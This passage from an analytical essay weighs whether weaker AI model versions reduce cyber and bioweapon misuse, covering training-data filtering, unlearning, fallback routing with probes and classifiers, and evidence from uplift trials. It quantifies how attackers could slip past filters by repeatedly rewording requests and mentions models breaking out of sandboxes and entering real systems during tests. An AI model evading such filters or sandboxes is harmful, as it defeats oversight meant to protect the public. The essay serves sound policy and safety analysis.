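Filtering removed about a tenth of the model's successes and doubled its failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. If failures are independent, an attacker who tries twice with the filtered model succeeds 96 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for one who tries once with the unfiltered model. Filtering matters more if there are tasks that the filtered model can never do.

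Suppose these percentages were the success rates of real attacks and, as in the earlier example, a success does 10 units of harm and a failure does 1. The cut would then reduce expected harm per attempt from 9.1 units to 8.3, and only about 10 percent more attempts would cancel that benefit.

This may understate how much filtering weakens a model on the hardest tasks. The unfiltered model scores 90.5 percent on the test, which leaves little room to measure how much better it is at those tasks. Similarly, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 looked the same when any flaw counted, and differed only in the number of complete exploits.

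K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, despite the filtering. US and British government testers had placed K3 well below the leading models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to the US standards agency NIST. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so a model can meet it and still be better at hacking than any other model Moonshot has released, as long as another developer's model is better. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), the company acknowledges that K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws but considers it less able to do so than other advanced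 models.

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, filtered the training material for Hy4, a model it released on 4 November, by purpose. It kept material on finding and fixing software flaws and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users to break into software. Without a score for an unfiltered Hy4, we can't tell how much of this result is due to the filtering and how much to the model's general ability.

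Tencent's dividing line also leaves the model able to find flaws, a skill that attackers use as well as defenders. The filter should make exploiting those flaws harder, so Hy4 may end up like Opus 5, good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them.

Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps since the government proposed a ban on exporting AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. The reporters Ding and Anderson found that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all had scaled-down offensive abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, so people cannot download and retrain it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect", and that no current method could eliminate the risk.

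### Removing knowledge afterwards, and the case of biology

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. The developer collects one set of texts representing what the model should forget and another representing what it should keep. Further training then makes the model worse at handling the first set while changing its behaviour on the second as little as possible.

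The 2024 experiment by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety is an early example. As TIME reported, the researchers used life-science and biomedical papers to represent dangerous biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which they picked by keyword, to represent hacking. They used Wikipedia text to represent the knowledge worth keeping. The larger model's score on the biology questions fell from 76 to 31 percent, which removed almost nine tenths of its advantage over guessing. On the cybersecurity questions, it lost about four fifths of that advantage.

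The 2024 researchers asked multiple-choice questions about facts, whereas Moonshot's model had to carry out an attack, so the 2024 result is not directly comparable with Moonshot's, though it looks far more drastic. A model that fails many of the questions can still complete a task, for example by looking up what it needs. Completing a task also requires planning, which a model may be unable to do even if it knows every answer. The 2024 experiment is best read as showing that unlearning could remove a lot of factual recall from the models of that time.

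The choice of texts also explains some of the side effects. Ordinary biomedical papers contain a lot of harmless information, so a model trained to forget them becomes worse at virology in general.

Further training can sometimes restore what a developer has removed. TIME noted that anyone with a model's weights could teach it the dangerous material again. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considered the removal method robust because the researchers had tried several ways of drawing the knowledge back out. Both claims can be true, since removal can withstand clever questions and still be undone by retraining. Removal therefore protects better in a model that stays on the developer's servers than in an open-weight one. Filtering the training data has an advantage in principle, because a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge to recover, but a person with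 suitable material can still try to teach it.

Results from recent models suggest that factual knowledge may no longer be the main limit on their ability in biology. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological ability, and slightly better on some of them. Leaving out cyber training had, unsurprisingly, not made Opus 5 weak in chemistry or biology. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, based on other evidence. According to thezvi's summary of Anthropic's explanation, Opus 5 spends effort on unproductive checks of its own work and over-engineers tasks because it misjudges their scope.

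Tencent describes Hy4 in similar terms. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, the company says the model has substantial knowledge of biology but is more limited than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. Both models seem to fall short in planning and judgement, which a test of facts would miss. Unlearning aimed at facts would neither cause nor fix this weakness. The weakness also offers less protection against experts than against novices, because an expert can notice a badly designed experiment and correct it.

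### Passing requests to an older model

Fallback leaves the strong model unchanged and controls which model answers each request. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, which numbered about 200 by then. Insurance Journal reported that Fable 5, the public version, passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8.

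The system must first recognise such requests. A small program called a *probe* monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that resembles harmful cyber use. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block them. Anthropic describes this design for Opus 5, which uses Fable 5's cyber filter with one exception.

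For a request that the filter catches, fallback to Opus 4.8 is by far the largest of the four cuts in capability. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a complete exploit in 88.4 percent of the Firefox attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent, so fallback lowers the available success rate tenfold. Improvements to the main model do not undo this reduction, because Opus 4.8 stays the same. Fable 5 keeps its full ability for all other requests.

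The weakness of this approach is that the filter can miss harmful requests. If it caught 95 percent of them (an invented figure), the average success rate on the Firefox test would be about 13 percent, still very low. But an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 20 would have a 64 percent chance of reaching the full version at least once. Real rewordings are not independent, and repeated attempts give the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

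These filters have done fairly well in tests. Before the release of Fable 5, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a trick that gets round the safeguards for many kinds of request, and found none. In roughly 100 hours of testing Opus 5, one contractor completed a single harmful task, using prompts that Anthropic does not expect to work on other tasks.

A filter this cautious also catches harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic loosened the cyber filter for Opus 5 and expected it to step in about 85 percent less often. Everyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search. Opus 5 nearly equals Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and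 neither its training nor the filter limits that skill much, so the public has something very close to the full version for this task.

### Weaker than what an attacker needs

"Weaker" can mean weaker than the full version, weaker than last year's model, or too weak to do harm. The evidence supports the first meaning for Opus 5 on most tests, for K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own comparison, and for the requests that Fable 5 passes on. The first premise requires only this, although the size of the reduction varies enormously.

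The second claim is false in every case that can be checked against published scores. Opus 5 and K3.1 Pro both outperform the models they replaced. Even Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic sends risky requests, compares well with the best models of 2025. In the CyScenarioBench results that Epoch AI collected, it completed 16.6 percent of the operations, while Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the end of 2025, completed none. A developer can make every new model weaker than the one it could have released and still give the public a model that is better at hacking each time.

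The third claim needs a different kind of evidence because it depends on the target as much as on the model. Neither a comparison with Mythos 5 nor a fall of ten points on a test can establish it. The UK institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small, poorly secured networks once it had access to them, which counts against the claim for that model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models getting into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, which also counts against the claim. Criminals do not seem to need the strongest model. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

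Tencent's assessment of Hy4 comes closest to the third claim, since it concerns what the model would add to a user's ability to do harm. To test such a claim for hacking, a developer would have to pick realistic targets, give attackers of varying skill the weaker model and ample time, and count how many more of them broke in with the model than without it.

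## Whether a milder version is used more

The argument's second premise is that attempts do not increase when the success rate is cut. They could increase because the developer releases a weaker version to more people or with fewer safeguards, because it costs less to run, or because users who fail try again. The larger the cut in the success rate, the more attempts can increase before they cancel out the reduction in harm.

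### The break-even condition

In the formula for expected harm, pS + (1 − p)F is the average harm per attempt. Call it h, and leave protective uses aside. Suppose weakening the model divides h by a factor k and changes the number of attempts from N₀ to N₁. The weaker version is riskier than the full one if

N₁h/k > N₀h, or N₁/N₀ > k

Wider use therefore cancels the gain only if it multiplies the number of attempts by more than k. In the earlier table, harm per attempt fell from 5.5 units to 1.45, so k was about 3.8.

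Real reductions in capability differ widely in k. If failed attacks do no harm, k is about 10 on the Firefox test for falling back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8, and about 1.1 for Moonshot's filtering. Only a very large increase in attacks would cancel the benefit of the fallback, but a slightly lower price might attract enough extra attacks to cancel the benefit of the filtering.

When separate causes increase use, their effects multiply. If wider release, a lower price and retrying each raise the number of attempts by 60 percent, there are 4.1 times as many attempts in total, which is more than the 3.8 in the example.

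Retrying alone can cancel the whole benefit of a weaker version. An attacker who keeps trying until something works needs an average of 1/p attempts, where p is the success rate. That is 2 attempts at 50 percent and 20 at 5 percent. Either way, the one success does 10 units of harm, but the weaker version also produces 19 failures instead of one. At 1 unit of harm per failure, the total per attacker rises from 11 units to 29. This is an extreme case, because few attackers have unlimited patience or money.

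### Wider release, lower prices and more persistence

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected organisations, but anyone can use Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model was available on all platforms at launch and became the default on one subscription plan. It costs half as much as Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and its filters are looser than Fable 5's. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, but doesn't require this for general access to Opus 5.

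Opus 5 is therefore weaker than Mythos 5, but also cheaper, more widely available and less closely watched. Its weakness doesn't explain all of these differences, since earlier Opus models were also public and Opus 5 costs the same as Opus 4.8. It more clearly explains the lighter filters, which Anthropic describes as "proportionally less restrictive". thezvi also presents them as a benefit of keeping the model small and leaving out cyber training.

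The 85 percent fall in interventions that Anthropic expected does not mean that many more attacks get through. Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. Anthropic found that Opus 5's filters catch nearly as large a share of harmful cyber requests as Fable 5's. Anthropic mainly unblocked searching source code for flaws. Opus 5 is almost as good at this as Mythos 5, so k is close to 1, and even a small rise in malicious searches would outweigh the benefit of the weaker model.

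A weaker model's lower price can matter even when the reduction in capability is larger. Opus 5 is half the price of Mythos 5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts with it, assuming each attempt uses the same amount of text and no filter intervenes. Going by the Firefox results, the budget that produces 88 exploits with Mythos 5 would produce 105 with Opus 5. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 built more than three times as many complete exploits as Opus 5, so half the price would not make up the difference.

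There is also a little evidence on persistence. In one version of ExploitBench, the testing program prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Anthropic reports that this raised Opus 5's average score from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16, a gain of about 5 percent. The UK AI Security Institute thought letting the model process more text would probably improve its results on the simulated networks.

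Publishing a model's weights can spread it much further and, as The Indian Express notes, leaves the developer less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. If Moonshot would have published an unfiltered model anyway, filtering reduced the risk. If it published only because filtering made the model seem acceptable, the comparison is with an unfiltered model kept on Moonshot's own servers, and a k of 1.1 leaves very little room for wider use.

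### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released a text generator called GPT-2 in stages, starting with the weakest version. It published a model with 124 million parameters in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

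The plan assumed that smaller models were less worrying. OpenAI thought people were more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent. On this view, a weaker version attracts fewer attempts at misuse. That is plausible for spam or propaganda, because a tool whose output needs heavy rewriting saves little work.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest.

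The episode can't show whether the smaller models were misused more, because there was so little sign of misuse at any size. The credibility scores also suggest that withholding the largest model after August reduced the danger very little.

Releasing a weaker version first can show a developer how people use a capability before the full version comes out. During its staged release, OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans for the largest one.

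The trial works only while the developer controls the full version. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a later case in which Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Low-tar cigarettes are a well-documented case of users compensating for a weaker product. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, manufacturers began to lower the tar that smoking machines measured in cigarettes, and public health authorities endorsed this in the 1960s. Measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60 percent in about 50 years, but the US National Cancer Institute (2001) found no sign that the design changes had benefited public health.

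The official machine took one two-second puff of 35 millilitres each minute. Many low-tar cigarettes had tiny holes around the filter that let in air to dilute the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. They also took larger and more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. They did this to get their usual nicotine. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, they got their usual tar too.

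Tobacco companies had designed the cigarettes to allow this. They had found that smokers abandoned brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they made cigarettes that gave a low reading on the machine but still gave smokers a full dose.

Estimates of how much smokers compensated vary. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands of their own accord appeared to compensate completely. *Comparative risk assessment of tobacco smoke constituents* cites an estimate that smokers make up about two thirds of the difference in yield, so halving the yield would cut the dose by only a sixth. It also cites the researchers Frenk and Dar, who reject the idea that smokers compensate for lost nicotine.

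A study of Japanese men, *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' urine. Men whose cigarettes had one eleventh the labelled nicotine yield of other men's still had more than half as much cotinine. Measured by cotinine, k was about 1.9, rather than the 11 implied by the labels.

The evidence on disease is mixed. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* found that the risk of lung cancer was 1.42 times as high in the highest-tar groups as in the lowest. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* links a fall in lung cancer deaths to lower tar, but it relies on data for whole populations and cautions against drawing conclusions about individual smokers.

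However, the National Cancer Institute compared two large American studies done more than 20 years apart and found that smokers in the later study had a higher risk of lung cancer, even though their cigarettes had much less measured tar. This held after adjusting for how much and how long they had smoked. The institute suggested that people who chose low-tar brands were more concerned about their health and more likely to quit or cut down, which could make the cigarettes look safer than they were.

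Ventilated filters may also have caused a new harm. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had increased one type of lung cancer, and implicated the filters (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, 2017, *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*).

Even if the 1.42 figure is right and lower tar explains all of it, 42 percent more smoking would cancel the benefit. Many smokers switched to low-tar brands instead of quitting, though quitting would have reduced their risk far more. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001) warns in its preface that these brands may have given smokers a false sense of reduced risk.

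The comparison with AI is closest when retrying is easy. Like the smoking machine, a hacking test with a fixed number of attempts measures one pattern of use, and real users can choose another. But retrying doesn't help with a step that the model can never do. Most AI users also don't seek a fixed number of successful attacks the way smokers seek a certain amount of nicotine. Cigarette brands that really delivered less nicotine lost their customers, and attackers may likewise abandon a model that is much weaker in practice as well as on tests.

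### Low-yield nuclear warheads

The worry about smaller nuclear weapons is that leaders may be more willing to use them. Around the end of 2019, the United States put a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on some of its submarine-launched missiles. Outside analysts estimate its yield at around 5 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

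Critics of low-yield nuclear weapons argue that a president who would never order a strike that could kill hundreds of thousands of people might order one on a single military base. George Shultz, a former secretary of state, warned the Senate in 2018 that talk of small nuclear weapons makes them seem usable. The other side could also mistake a small strike for the start of a larger attack, since it cannot tell which warhead an incoming missile carries.

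Supporters reply that the smaller warhead makes nuclear war less likely. The Trump administration argued in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, expecting the United States to back down because American weapons were too destructive for a proportionate response. On this view, a low-yield warhead deters Russia from striking first by making the American threat to respond more believable. The Biden administration kept the warhead in its 2022 review for similar reasons.

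The two sides disagree about whether N rises or falls, and there is no direct evidence because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, so cutting the yield by a factor of 18 makes the area only about seven times smaller. Escalation can reduce k further. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large strike leads to a full nuclear war doing 1,000 units of harm, while a small strike does 1 unit of harm and has a 20 percent chance of leading to the same war. The expected harm of the small strike is 201 units, so k is about 5, and use would have to become about five times as likely to cancel the reduction in harm.

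The argument about willingness partly applies to AI. A person who would not help to black out a city might still use a weaker model to vandalise a website. The reply about deterrence applies less well, because deterrence needs an opponent who knows about the weapon and fears retaliation. Criminals who use a public model are often anonymous, and their access to it deters nobody. The reply applies better to a government that keeps a limited cyber weapon for retaliation.

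### Holding use down

A developer can weaken a model without letting its use grow. It can keep the price up, limit the number of requests, or reserve some functions for users it has checked. Opus 5 is less capable, but Anthropic still blocks ordinary users from writing exploits with it, and lifts some restrictions for approved security researchers. Anthropic doubts it can prevent every way around Fable 5's filters, but aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

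Monitoring is especially useful with a weaker model, because an attacker who fails more often has to make more attempts, and each failure could get them caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q, and the attacker keeps trying until they succeed or the developer bans them. The chance that they succeed is then p/(p + q − pq).

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Full version (p = 0.5) | Weaker version (p = 0.05) |
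|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 20% | 83% | 21% |

Weakening the model does not stop this attacker if there is no monitoring, but it cuts their chance of success by three quarters if each failure carries a 20 percent chance of a ban. An attacker who can easily open new accounts regains part of that chance, so checking who users are also matters.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban anyone, so q is zero unless a hosting company or the police step in. An attacker who can run the model privately is limited mainly by the cost of computing and by what each failed attempt reveals to the target.

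## Unreliable help with biological and chemical weapons

Hackers can make up for much of a weaker model's unreliability by retrying, but retrying should help less in a laboratory, where mistakes are harder to notice. An AI system that is often wrong could therefore stop a would-be weapon maker from succeeding at all. It could also help them get further than they would have alone, far enough to hurt somebody.

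### A trial in a working laboratory

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could search the internet. 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

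Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff taught safety but not technique, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. They could attempt each task as often as time allowed.

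Only 4 of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) finished all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people (6.6 percent) who had only the internet. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group). That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

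Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. AI users were ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of assembling the DNA, which counts as finishing that task.

Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling, although the same model implies an 85 percent probability that AI helped at least a little. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

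The main comparison is weak because too few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is poor evidence that AI gave no help, but much better evidence that the help was not enormous. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the same interpretation.

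Even so, the result surprised people. Before the trial, experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 27 percent of AI users and 12 percent of the others to finish. Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results, according to Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writing for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026).

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

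The low completion rates have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a developer. Novices may have failed because they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. In that case, a more reliable model would not have helped them much, and making a model less reliable would add little protection. Or they may have failed because the models' errors misled them, in which case making a model more reliable would remove that protection.

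The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. AI users first requested materials sooner than participants without AI, but their requests were correct about as often. Joe Torres, another senior author, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

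The DNA task supports the tacit-knowledge explanation less than it first seemed to. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials for it, 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, from the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and 4 more used a method that could not work. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded in the lab, 12 (41 percent) did.

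If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, a computer can do it, and about half of the participants who reached that step failed it.

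Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also doubt that an attacker's inexperience offers much protection. They argue that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. They agree that it takes years to acquire expert judgement, such as the ability to diagnose an experimental failure nobody has documented, but they think the simplest routes to harm may not require it.

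Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that caused participants to fail in 2025, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This supports the argument that a weaker model is safer, at least for novices. If wrong advice was a large part of the barrier, that barrier is shrinking with each generation of models, and a developer who offers a less reliable version keeps some of it in place.

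### Getting further without finishing

Extra progress does not by itself make a catastrophe more likely, because an unfinished virus can't infect anyone. But Hong and colleagues think people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. A real plotter also has more than eight weeks and can look for help with the remaining steps.

A failed attempt can also do more harm the further it gets. Someone who gives up near the end, rather than while still reading, may be left with a toxic or infectious product and perhaps no safe way to store or destroy it. But they will also have ordered more materials and spent more time on the project, so other people will have had more chances to notice.

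AI users in the trial were also more likely to start the tasks. This is a small piece of evidence that partial help leads to more attempts, though the participants were paid volunteers in a laboratory, not people deciding whether to make a weapon. Between the second and the eighth week, AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell, while people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped. Beginners may therefore try an unreliable model because of its reputation, then give up on it after using it.

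The trial could overstate or understate the true risk because it leaves out much of what a real attempt involves. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. This made success easier than it would be for someone planning an attack. But 40 percent of the AI users never gave the models a photograph of their work, and more practised users might have got better help.

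### Why novices do better at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long coding task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

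The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. The share of correct answers more than tripled, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

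In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus from genetic material, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The interval for this estimate was 2.8 to 7.9.

These results differ from Active Site's partly because more than half of the internet group could already grow cells, so AI could not have tripled the success rate. A bigger reason is that a test question requires only a right answer. In a laboratory, a person needs a series of right answers and has to carry out each one, so errors accumulate as they did in the 20-step calculation. An accuracy of 17 percent is impressive for a novice on very hard questions, but a project that depended on several such answers would almost certainly fail.

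Lack of manual skill can't explain all the failures, since many of Active Site's participants made mistakes while choosing pieces of DNA on a computer. On a coding task involving DNA fragments, Zhang and colleagues' participants scored 0.778 out of 1 with AI and 0.167 without it. Those participants could program, and some people in the study had tested language models before. A model may be fairly dependable for a novice who knows how to question it, even if it is unreliable for other novices.

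AI gave no advantage on one task in the study, a long virology problem, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mostly by finding it. If so, a weaker model that can still search the literature well may provide much of the uplift of the full version.

The study also found that when participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time with AI and 35 percent without it. AI users were better calibrated, but they were also more confident overall.

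### Stronger models and more skilled users

Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This finding is not enough to determine how much the AI contributed, because a few of Active Site's participants succeeded without AI.

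The evidence on the strongest models is mostly about experts and planning. Hindustan Times describes tests in which Anthropic's models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet. But every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often developed it enthusiastically instead of suggesting an alternative.

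*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes similarly mixed results from Anthropic's November tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific assignment with the model, and 27 of the 32 participants said it would have been impossible in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably would not have succeeded.

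Anthropic nevertheless concluded in September that the previous model, Mythos 5.1, had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with known weapons, but not the higher one, which covers new weapons. On this assessment, the model's errors are still enough protection against new weapons but no longer against known ones, for which Anthropic also relies on safeguards.

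Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from cold war bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Such people are much rarer than novices, but they also start much closer to being able to make a weapon.

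The risk therefore depends largely on which weaker model a developer offers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests, so this fallback reduces capability much less than the one for hacking. Opus 5 dates from July 2026 and does not make the mistakes that models made in 2025, so the protection has to come mainly from what it still refuses to answer.

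### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, is based on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row.

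The biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993, the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released large quantities of material around Tokyo. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the releases apparently harmed no one. He thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous agent, and that it would have faced several other obstacles even if it had.

Bleek's account supports the argument that long projects are fragile. An assistant that fixed only one of the cult's mistakes would not have changed the outcome, but one that gave good advice at every stage might have. The two assistants differ mostly in reliability.

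The chemical programme was less fragile. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The sarin was impure, but it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Success in making a chemical weapon is a matter of degree, so a model that helps someone make even a poor one can contribute to many deaths.

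CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Danzig explained the difference when he presented the study. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas people with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. Unreliable advice is therefore likely to be less of an obstacle in chemistry, and the Active Site trial, which tested only biology, may lead people to underestimate the risk of chemical weapons.

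The cult persisted despite its failures. It released its supposed toxin even though mice had shown no reaction to it. After its first biological attacks failed, it tried again, and it eventually turned from biological to chemical weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time. A model that is unreliable only in biology could also spare the would-be victims of a biological attack but push a determined group to switch to another kind of weapon that works.

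Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts to make weapons did not expose the cult. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell and a strange residue near one of its buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Mistakes give the authorities more chances to catch a weapon maker, but this helps only if the authorities follow up on the evidence.

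Accidents were common too. Cult members inhaled what they believed was anthrax, and one fell into a tank of supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but neither the bacteria nor the toxin made anyone ill. Bleek thinks members would almost certainly have infected or poisoned themselves if the agents had been potent. The chemical programme was more competent than the biological one and therefore more dangerous to its own staff. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult continued despite repeated accidents.

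The cult's history suggests that failed attempts do little harm when people know very little, more once they can make something dangerous, and possibly less again if they learn to handle it safely. But one unusual cult is weak evidence about what other groups would do, and this one had no AI.

### Mass-casualty weapons

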